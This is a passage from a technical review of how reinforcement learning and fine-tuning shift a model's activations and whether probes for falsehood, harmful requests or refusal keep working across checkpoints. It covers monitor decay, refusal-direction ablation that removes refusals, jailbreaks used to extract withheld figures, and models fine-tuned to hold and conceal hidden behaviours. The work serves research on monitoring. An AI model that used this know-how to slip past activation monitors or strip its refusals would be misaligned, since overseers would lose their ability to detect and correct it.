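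The early checkpoint does surprisingly well for a model that often got these questions wrong itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes, so a checkpoint that would have given one wrong answer may still rate the right answer above another checkpoint's wrong one. This works only while the judging model has learned enough of the relevant facts. They also tested a fixed outside judge built on Qwen3-8B. It matched the later checkpoints' own ratings on the smaller Olmo's contrast sets but did worse than them on those of the two stronger models, whose questions it more often couldn't answer. A frozen reference model has the same problem if its policy keeps learning facts.

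Reinforcement learning probably changes factual knowledge less than pretraining does, but it can change performance a great deal. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models, question by question, with the checkpoints they came from. Post-training from a base model caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. A policy trained to reason may therefore disagree with its reference model quite often in mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found no benefit from a model's own activations, and less often in factual recall, where they did find one.

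Harmon and colleagues point out that when a fine-tuned model gives more correct answers, the gain often comes from better use of knowledge it already had rather than from new knowledge. In such cases the reference model may represent the right answer internally even though it would not have given it, so its frozen activations could still be used to judge the fine-tuned model's output.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. A developer would give the policy and the reference model the same prompts, label both sets of answers, and keep the prompts that only one model answered correctly. Probes on each model's activations would then score the policy's responses to those prompts. The developer should train the policy's probe on the policy itself, because a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint could make the policy's activations look less informative than they are. In Wang and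 colleagues' experiment, adapters trained on early checkpoints and moved unchanged to later ones beat the early checkpoint's reading in only three of six cases.

The choice of tokens could also matter. Laubrock found post-training changes mainly at the position where the model forms its answer, so the policy's own activations may add more at the end of the prompt than over the response. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, so the labels need fresh answers from the current policy. Open-ended questions are also safer than multiple choice. Harmon and colleagues calculate that two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions will falsely appear to show forgetting a quarter of the time.

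The main drawback is the number of prompts needed. Wang and colleagues used only TriviaQA and Jeopardy contrast sets that had at least 500 questions. If the policy and the reference model differ on 3% of prompts, collecting 500 disagreements takes about 17,000 prompts, each with two labelled answers.

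## How far training moves a model's representations

For a given response, the frozen and live readings differ only because training has changed the policy's activations on that text. If training has barely changed them, a developer can skip the live reading. Researchers have measured this representational drift in several ways, and the same model can show little drift on one measure and a lot on another.

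### Measures of drift

To measure drift, researchers give both models the same text, so that any difference comes from the weights. The simplest comparison takes the reference model's activations h₀ at one token and the policy's activations h₁ at the same token, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h₀, h₁) = (h₀ · h₁) / (|h₀| |h₁|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) averages it over every token of up to 100 test texts per task. Vectors can differ substantially even when their cosine is close to 1. At 0.96, two vectors of equal length are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one.

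Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' patterns of similarity across many texts. If the reference model's activations are similar for two texts and very different for a third, CKA is high when the policy's activations follow the same pattern. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that CKA stays near 1 if training only rotates the whole activation space, however far the cosine similarity falls. Such a rotation could still ruin a probe trained beforehand, because its weights would point in the original direction.

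For a probe, the movement of a single direction matters more. Let μ₊ be the mean activation over texts with some property, such as a false claim, and μ₋ the mean over texts without it. The difference d = μ₊ − μ₋ is a direction for that property. A researcher can compute d in both the reference model (d₀) and the policy (d₁). The angle θ between d₀ and d₁ measures how far the direction rotated, and the ratio |d₁| / |d₀| shows whether training moved the two groups of texts closer together or further apart. If a probe's weights are the unit vector along d₀, the gap between the groups' average scores in the policy is |d₁| cos θ, which shrinks if the direction rotates or the groups move closer together.

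Researchers can also compare how active each feature of a sparse autoencoder is before and after training. If ā_f(0) is the mean activity of feature f at the start and ā_f(T) its mean activity at the end, the drift of that feature is

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

This measure can show what kind of content changed, which cosine similarity can't. But it misses any change in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

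### Splitting a change in score into text and computation

Actual training changes both the policy's weights and the text it writes, so a developer who sees a probe's average score rise has to separate the effects of the two. Suppose a probe for unsupported claims gives these invented average scores on responses to a fixed set of prompts.

| Text | Activations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Old text, by the reference model | Reference model | 0.20 |
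| New text, by the policy | Reference model | 0.50 |
| New text, by the policy | Policy | 0.35 |

Write S(text; reader) for the average score. Then

S(new; policy) − S(old; reference) = [S(new; reference) − S(old; reference)] + [S(new; policy) − S(new; reference)]

or 0.15 = 0.30 − 0.15. The text part, 0.30, comes from giving the same reader new text. The computation part, −0.15, comes from giving the same text to a new reader. A developer who takes only frozen readings sees a rise of 0.30, and one who takes only live readings after training begins sees a rise of 0.15. Both are measuring correctly.

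The text part is fairly easy to interpret. The original model represents the new responses as more like unsupported claims than the old ones. The computation part is harder to interpret. The policy may have learned facts during training that make some of these claims familiar, or its direction for unsupported claims may have rotated, so that the old probe now scores them too low. Checking the claims helps test the first explanation, and refitting the probe on the policy's activations helps test the second.

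The split also depends on the order of the two steps. If the policy's activations on the old text give 0.15, the computation part is −0.05 on the old text and −0.15 on the new. In this case, training changed the reading more on the kind of text the policy now writes, so drift measured only on a fixed set of old texts would understate the difference between the frozen and live readings.

### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

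Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurement of the computation part under reinforcement learning, in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Their main method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An answer earned the reward only if the number was correct and appeared inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags.

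Comparing features across checkpoints is difficult because separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues avoided this by training a single autoencoder on pooled activations from 13 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 600. They froze it and ran every checkpoint's activations through it, so each feature stood for the same direction throughout. The main dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so differences in the responses could not affect the result.

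The drift was gradual and grew with depth. The largest change in any feature's mean activity was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, the layer studied most closely in this 28-layer model. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active mostly responded to formatting and solution layout: paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step, the edges of mathematical notation, and arithmetic operators. Those that became less active responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting phrases.

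These layer figures show where drift concentrates better than they show how large it is. Each layer had its own dictionary, and Du and colleagues found that the drift of a single strongly amplified feature ranged from 0.16 to 0.81 across runs with different problem sets and algorithms. The change also looks larger when measured by the overlap between the features active in the original model and those active in the trained one (shared features divided by all features active in either), which fell from 1 to 0.716. The dictionary also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and drift in that part would not show up.

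When the researchers added the amplified formatting directions to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and properly wrapped rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. If the wrapper is ignored, the trained model was correct only slightly more often than the original, at 30.8% against 27.5%. This short training therefore mostly made the model more likely to present its answers in the rewarded form.

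The trained model relied on a small set of features for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Yet forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through training. The trained model kept these features active as it wrote, while in the original model their activity faded. A measurement at the last prompt token would miss a difference that develops during the response, which is the text usually scored through a frozen model.

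In one of their runs, heavy training shortened the model's responses to its training problems from 205 tokens to 9, because the model had learned to write just the answer in its tags. The arithmetic features nevertheless remained stable, and the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length to problems from other sets. In such a run, a reading from the frozen model, averaged over the tokens of a response, could change a great deal because of the text alone.

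The study is moderately encouraging for detecting falsehoods, because a falsehood probe should not depend on formatting features. But a reward for correct arithmetic is unlikely to change how a model represents honesty, and a different reward might change it.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning seems to move representations further than reinforcement learning does. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning based on the correctness of its final answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on full solutions written by a larger model. They did this with Qwen models of 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B.

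To compare the results they used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the lengths of these vectors show how much each model uses it. For feature k the researchers computed

(length in tuned model) / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

A value of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally, 1 means only the tuned model has it, and 0 means only the base model has it. After either kind of training, most features lay near 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning also produced a substantial number above 0.8 and some close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme.

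The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The crosscoders also covered only the middle layer, and Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused little drift before the late layers. The result may therefore understate how much reinforcement learning changes a model overall.

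In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using learning rates that differed only two- to fourfold. They trained four instruction-tuned models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming and tested traits that the training did not target, such as refusing harmful requests and agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. These traits shifted by an average of 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 after reinforcement learning. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 shifted clearly under supervised fine-tuning and 3 under reinforcement learning.

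The same pattern appeared in the activations. For seven concepts, including refusal, power-seeking and sycophancy, Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between the mean activations of positive and negative examples after training, and divided it by the distance before training. Supervised fine-tuning pushed several ratios below 1, most notably for refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning left them near 1. Across checkpoints, changes in the ratios correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95. However, the ratio doesn't detect rotation. If the direction between the two means rotated but its length stayed the same, the ratio would still be 1, and a probe trained on the original model could fail.

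Elcock and colleagues also found that during supervised fine-tuning, some traits such as sycophancy worsened early and then partly returned to their starting level, while the distance between the model's activations and the original's kept growing. In a case like this, a measurement from the frozen model's activations on the fine-tuned model's text could return to its earlier value even though the fine-tuned model had moved further from the original.

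Shi and colleagues had the larger gap in learning rates but used no KL penalty, while Elcock and colleagues had a smaller gap and used a weak KL penalty in their reinforcement learning. Neither the learning rate nor the penalty can easily explain both results alone, though each may have contributed. Another likely cause is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, whereas supervised fine-tuning in both studies used solutions from elsewhere. If the difference is real, it is a reason to use the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference model, since the policy will probably stay closer to it than to the original base model.

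In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained models further on about 27 billion tokens of text chosen mainly for mathematics, code and science, then applied reinforcement learning. The first stage changed more than 90% of the weights, and the second changed about 5%. In the three models whose activations they compared, CKA between the versions before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998.

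A small change in weights can noticeably change activations. In a small run, reinforcement learning on synthetic arithmetic changed the weight matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B by only about 0.03% on average. When the original and trained versions processed the same correct solutions, their activations differed by almost nothing in the first layers, but by about 25% of the activations' size in the last. Random weight changes of the same size changed the late layers' activations roughly a hundred times less. This was a single run on a very small model, but it suggests that counting changed weights is a poor way to estimate drift.

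### How a small average drift can break a probe

Chopra's measurements show how much an average can hide. Chopra fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model separately on four supervised tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model then converted the activations of the original and fine-tuned models into features. The table gives the cosine between the original and fine-tuned activations, and between their features.

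| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Part of the gap between the feature cosines and the activation cosines arises because the autoencoder sets a feature to zero whenever its value falls below a threshold, so a slight change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. The feature cosines may therefore exaggerate the change. But the activation cosines can understate it, because they mostly reflect any large component the vectors share.

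An invented example shows how a small change in representations can break a probe. Suppose that activations for true and false claims share a component 100 units long. False claims lie 2 units from this common point along a direction u, and true claims lie 2 units the other way. Training then moves this difference to a new direction v, at right angles to u and to the common component, and changes nothing else. Each vector changes by only 2.8 units, and the cosine between old and new is 0.9996. CKA stays at 1 because the claims keep the same positions relative to one another. But a probe along u now gives true and false claims the same score, so its AUC falls to 0.5, although a new probe along v would separate them perfectly.

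A much larger drift can also be harmless. If a vector of length 100 moves by 28 units at right angles to the probe's weights, the cosine falls to about 0.96 but the score doesn't change. Movement in a random direction would also have little effect on the score, because in 4,096 dimensions typically only about 1/64 of it lies along any given direction, which is less than half a unit here. Training doesn't move activations at random, though. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B run, a single direction accounted for 40 to 50% of the change in activations in the early and middle layers. Whether a probe still works after such a concentrated change depends on how close its own direction is to the direction of the change.

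Ordinary reinforcement learning can move the direction a probe reads far enough to make the probe less accurate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studied public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from reinforcement learning on a coding task. To test whether the model keeps track of pairs, each prompt assigns a task to each of several names, adds distracting text, and asks for one name's task. A probe then tries to read that task from the activations. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% after the reinforcement learning, although the reward did not include a probe. A probe refitted to the trained model reached 79.2%.

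Refitting therefore recovered about half of the 15 points that the old probe had lost. The activations still contained the information behind that half, but no longer where the old probe measured it. The other half may reflect a real weakening of the representation or a change to a form that a linear probe can't detect. Tracking pairs is very different from deception, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast a deception probe would decay. They do show that a particular probe may no longer work even when a policy is very similar overall to its predecessor.

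Other measurements also suggest that much of the information a probe reads remains in the activations after further training makes the probe unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retrained probes recovered most of the performance that the old probes had lost through fine-tuning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which probes matched to one stage of a model's training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. A linear map between the old and new activations, plus a constant shift, restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing the space along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions, so the angle between two directions doesn't fully describe what training changed.

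This kind of drift makes the frozen and live readings measure different things. The probe and the reference model stay matched throughout training, so a change in the frozen reading always means that the text has changed, as the original model represents it. Measuring the policy's own state requires a live reading with a refitted probe.

### Short runs and long ones

Most of the reinforcement learning runs behind these results were short. Elcock and colleagues trained for 150 to 200 steps, with one run per condition. Shi and colleagues made one pass through their problems, or about 370 batches, and the last of Du and colleagues' 13 checkpoints is at step 600. None of the models had more than 24 billion parameters. The leading developers don't seem to have published the length of their current runs, but they train much larger models on a far wider range of tasks. There is little reason to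 assume that drift stays as small in those runs.

Drift appears to slow down during training, which is a reason for optimism. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the increase in feature activity happened in the first 50 steps, and Runwal and colleagues found that most weight changes came within the first 200 to 400. But the training schedule may explain some of the later slowing. Du and colleagues traced an apparent performance plateau to a falling learning rate. When they restarted from the plateau with a constant rate and trained for another 2,000 steps, the model's accuracy, ignoring the wrapper, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They reported no matching drift figures for this longer run.

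Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that drift doesn't end early. Under supervised fine-tuning, many of the 50 features most specific to the tuned model entered that group early and stayed in it. Under reinforcement learning, the top 50 features changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next, and the overlap grew only towards the end. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point on average while the features that distinguish it keep changing, so a probe that still works at step 200 would need to be checked again at step 2,000.

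The longest measurements come from pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmark questions. A probe fitted to the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus at step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000, and probes from other early checkpoints scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on later ones. This stability may be due in large part to the property being predicted. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so a probe that recognises them can keep working even if it reveals little about how the model has changed.

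## Do probes from the earlier checkpoint work on later ones?

Measures of drift give only a rough idea of whether an old probe will still work, so several groups have tested this directly by training a probe on one checkpoint, running it unchanged on a later one, and checking whether it still separates the classes. Most of these tests train the probe on a base model and run it on a chat or reasoning model built from that base. The difference between those two models is usually bigger than the change reinforcement learning makes to an already fine-tuned checkpoint.

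### What a transfer test measures

For a text T, let h₀(T) be the earlier checkpoint's activations and h₁(T) the later one's. With the same weights w and constant b, the frozen reading is w · h₀(T) + b and the transferred probe gives w · h₁(T) + b. The two differ by

w · (h₁(T) − h₀(T))

If each text's probe score is nearly the same on both checkpoints, the readings agree. If every score shifts by the same large amount, the ranking and AUC don't change, but many scores may cross the threshold for a flag. If the shift varies from text to text, the probe can have the same AUC on both checkpoints and still make different mistakes on each.

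A successful transfer shows that texts with the property lie further along w in both models. It doesn't show that the later model uses the property when it generates text. The deletion experiments with truth and toxicity probes found that much of what a probe detects has little effect on a model's output, and that could be true of both checkpoints.

Transfer experiments also test the live reading with an old probe, where a developer trains a probe on a base model and runs it on the finished policy. The frozen reading would judge text just as accurately if transfer failed completely. Successful transfer supports it only indirectly, by making it more plausible that the policy represents the property the way the reference model does. That support is limited to the kind of text tested, which is mostly prompts or short statements rather than responses the later model wrote.

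### Harmful requests after distillation and chat training

Tsatsos ran the broadest of these tests, using probes that detect harmful requests. The test covered four base models, each with a chat version from its developer and a reasoning version from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning versions by distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model with the 450 prompts of XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, and tested it only on types of prompt left out of its training. The angle in the table is the rotation of the "safety direction", the difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts.

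| Base model and successor | Rotation | Old probe on base | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
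| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on 1,974 prompts from a separate collection, OR-Bench. But the confidence interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true interval is wider because the test groups shared most of their training prompts. The AUC was therefore similar, but the test was too small to show that it was the same.

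The study excludes reinforcement learning, the case that matters most for a policy in training. Tsatsos did check one checkpoint per family that other researchers had trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine of 0.9998 or higher with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos dropped these checkpoints because a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe still works after the model changes. That seems right, but the result is still mildly encouraging for anyone using an old probe after a light round of reinforcement learning. It is weak evidence about heavier training, such as the coding run that lowered an Olmo probe's accuracy by 15 points.

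### Why a rotation of 35 degrees costs so little

A probe measures only differences along its direction w. If w is at an angle θ to the line between the two classes' centres, the probe measures cos θ times the distance between them. If both classes also have the same spread σ in every direction, a new probe along that line would separate them by d′, the distance between the centres divided by σ, and the old probe would separate them by d′ cos θ.

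When the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, separation converts to AUC by

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the distilled Llama model, whose new probe has an AUC of 0.930, or a separation of about 2.09. A rotation of 35° would cut this to 1.71, for an AUC of about 0.89. A rotation of 60° would give 0.77, and only at 90° would the old probe be guessing. The cosine falls slowly at first, so moderate rotations do limited damage.

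The distilled models lost even less than this. Judging by the angles alone, the old probes should have kept 0.82 to 0.86 of the separation available to a new probe, but they kept 0.88 to 0.98. This is probably because θ is the angle between the two models' safety directions, and a trained probe's weights needn't lie along either of them. If training moves the centres further apart at right angles to w, θ grows but the old probe's scores don't change. The table fits this explanation, since new probes on the successors beat the old probe on the base model in all eight cases. So in the distilled models, at least half of the gap between the old probe and a new one is a gain that the old probe can't use, rather than accuracy it lost. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory, since it rests on four models, and the chat models didn't show it consistently.

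The angle also predicted probe performance poorly. The five largest rotations came with AUC changes of −0.011 to +0.010, while two rotations of about 17° came with gains of 0.027 and 0.006. Distillation rotated directions unrelated to harm by similar amounts. Tsatsos tested this with 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Measuring an old probe's AUC on labelled examples is therefore a better way to check whether it still works than measuring the angle.

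### The ranking carries over better than the threshold

A classifier that only counts words transfers perfectly between models, because it doesn't use their activations. The more a probe relies on the same word cues, the weaker its transfer is as evidence of shared representations. The best text-only baseline in Tsatsos's tests, which counts sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the baseline fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840. The lowest-scoring probe, on Llama, was barely ahead of the baseline, so its successful transfer on OR-Bench is weak evidence of shared representations.

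OR-Bench also contains many harmless requests that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of these, along with 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming requests, although their AUC had hardly changed. The scores had probably shifted upwards overall, as in the case where w · (h₁(T) − h₀(T)) is roughly the same for every text.

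New text can make a threshold as unreliable as new weights can. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Using a frozen model to read the outputs avoids threshold errors caused by new weights, but does not reduce those caused by new text. The developer would have to keep resetting the threshold as the policy's style changes.

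### Truth carries over, refusal mostly doesn't

Pretraining gives base models reason to represent the difference between true and false statements, because the text contains many of both. It gives them much less reason to represent a decision to decline a request, which post-training teaches. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared the directions for truth and refusal before and after post-training.

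Truth probes built on the base model worked about as well on later models as those models' own probes. The researchers built each probe from the difference between mean activations for true and false statements, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India". They used six datasets, testing on each one a probe built from the other five. They ran the base model's probe on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and on a version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning only. Its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below that of the model's own probe to 4.7 points above, and was higher in 12 of 18 comparisons. The researchers excluded a fine-tuned Mistral model whose results on these datasets were no better than guessing.

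They also tested whether the direction affects the later model's answers. They asked each model whether a statement was true or false, then added the direction to its activations or subtracted it from them to try to reverse the answer. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the chat Llama's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88 and the base model's scored 0.66 to 0.90. This shows that the later model's answers depend on something along the old direction, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show. But the models were answering direct questions about given statements, and a model writing a biography may not use the direction in the same way.

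The result for refusal was very different. The refusal direction is the difference between mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers removed this direction while the model responded to 100 harmful requests, which should stop refusals, and added it while the model responded to 100 harmless ones, which should cause refusals.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
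|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified chat model) | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Du, Li and colleagues report very low cosine similarity between the base model's refusal direction and those of the two later Llama models, whereas the three models' truth directions were all highly similar. Part of the gap may come from the method, since they used the token position that worked best in each Llama model, and it was different in all three. Gemma 2 9B behaved much like Llama. In the small Qwen 1.5 0.5B, however, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% that remained after removing the chat model's own direction.

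The base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17%, so the direction hardly controlled refusals even in the model it came from. It probably captured what harmful requests have in common as text more than any tendency to refuse them. That would also explain why Tsatsos's probes transferred so well with similar training data. Recognising a harmful request is a different task from making a model refuse it. Du, Li and colleagues tested refusal only by steering and didn't measure a probe's accuracy, so the base direction might still have classified the requests well in the chat model.

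This is a further reason to choose a late reference model. A direction from the supervised fine-tuned Llama worked far better on the chat model than a direction from the base model, although different developers tuned those two models separately from the same base, so neither is a later checkpoint of the other. A late reference model would still have the same problem with any behaviour that reinforcement learning builds afterwards.

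Another of their experiments found a similar asymmetry for facts. They copied activations from one model into another while it judged a false statement, to see whether this would change its answer to "true". Copying from the base model into the later models almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. In that case, a probe from the earlier checkpoint can keep working but miss whatever the new representations add.

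### The same information in a model that withholds it

Post-training often stops a model from stating information it still contains. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked models for figures that chat models usually refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ or an occupation's rate of substance abuse. Many of these quantities have no reliable true value, and the researchers wanted to predict only what a model would say.

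They gave each base model the words "This document describes", followed by the name of a country, occupation, political figure or invented person. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token to predict the number the base model gave when asked. They then ran the probe on the chat model's activations and compared its predictions with the chat model's answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

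Shrivastava and Holtzman say only that the base model's probes "sometimes transfer" to the chat model. For many questions, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. On Gemma 2 9B, probes trained on the chat model correlated with its answers at around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Transfer was much worse in other cases, especially for political figures and invented names, where the chat model's own probes were often poor too.

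Where transfer succeeded, the same probe gave similar readings on the base and chat models even though the base model states a number and the chat model declines to, so the readings can't be used to tell which model is running.

The researchers also argue that the chat models use this information. They asked the models for up to 15,000 pairwise comparisons, such as which of two countries has more income inequality, and turned the answers into rankings. For two questions about occupations, the rankings correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. But those probes came from the chat models themselves, each figure is for the best layer, and the researchers needed a jailbreak to get the comparisons. Such correlations are weaker evidence that the models use the information than the steering experiments on truth are.

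### Broken probe or changed belief?

A transferred probe's accuracy can fall because the probe has stopped working, or because the later model represents the facts differently, in which case the fall reflects a real change in the model. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) follows one truth probe through a series of fine-tuned models in which both may have happened.

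The probe was trained on an already post-trained model's activations for 1,600 plain statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. The model was then fine-tuned on synthetic documents describing an invented world, to give it one of four hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself. As a side effect, the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the models also began to treat made-up companies and drugs as real.

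On Qwen3-14B, the old probe's AUC was lower on the fine-tuned models' activations than on the original model's. Averaged over the four behaviours, it fell only from 1.00 to 0.98 on plain statements like those in the probe's training data, but from 0.98 to 0.90 when the statements appeared inside a chat, and from 0.84 to 0.65 on sentences claiming that some real or fictional thing exists.

The probe's accuracy on plain statements suggests that it could still detect truth fairly well, and the model's answers confirm that its beliefs about fictional things had changed. Most of the large drop therefore probably reflects a change in the model, but the fall in the chat setting suggests that the probe also got somewhat worse at detecting truth. Separating these two effects required the unrelated statements as a control.

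On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUC for real and fictional things fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, although the model's answers changed about as much. The gap between its average scores for real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 points to 11.1, so here too the probe ranked things nearly as well as before, but a fixed threshold might have stopped working. More training did not always make the probe less accurate. After another round of supervised fine-tuning, which taught the Qwen models to conceal their behaviour, the old probe reached 0.91, better than on the original model.

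The AUC also depended on which model the update was learned on. When Nutter and colleagues learned the same update on the base model and then added it to the post-trained weights, the AUC on Qwen for real and fictional things was 0.75 instead of 0.65.

### Dictionaries that still fit while their features change

A sparse autoencoder tests many directions at once because it rebuilds a whole activation from its dictionary of features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models and measured the share of activation variance they failed to explain. Giving the base model chat conversations instead of web text raised that share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%, so changing the text had a larger effect here than changing the weights.

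Good reconstruction didn't mean that the same features were active. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the autoencoders still captured much of what was specific to the chat model, but typically only 10% to 50% of the active features were common to both models. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that training keeps the old features but changes when they are active.

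They then used refusal to show how this can affect a monitor. In Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list reduced it only to about 70%. A monitor that relied on features chosen from the base model would therefore have tracked mostly the wrong ones in the chat model, even though the dictionary itself still worked.

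Sometimes the dictionary fails as well. A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tried a base model's dictionary on a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for mathematics, whose activations had an average cosine of 0.965 with the base model's. The variance explained fell from 0.68 to 0.58, which is still usable. On a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python, with an average cosine of 0.669, it fell from 0.97 to −10.27, far worse than guessing the average activation every time. The Gemma model had been trained for chat before Python, and earlier work had found an unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions. About a tenth of the ordinary features sampled still responded to much the same tokens as before.

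### Failures that a simple correction might fix

Some probes may fail to transfer because fine-tuning has rotated, stretched or shifted the whole activation space. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, with no loss of performance on the task. Such affine transformations don't affect a probe in this form. Using these probes, they found that affine transformations partly explained the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models in some cases, and that the structure of the space had changed less than other methods indicated. This agrees with the in-training results, where a linear map and a constant shift restored the probes in all nine cases.

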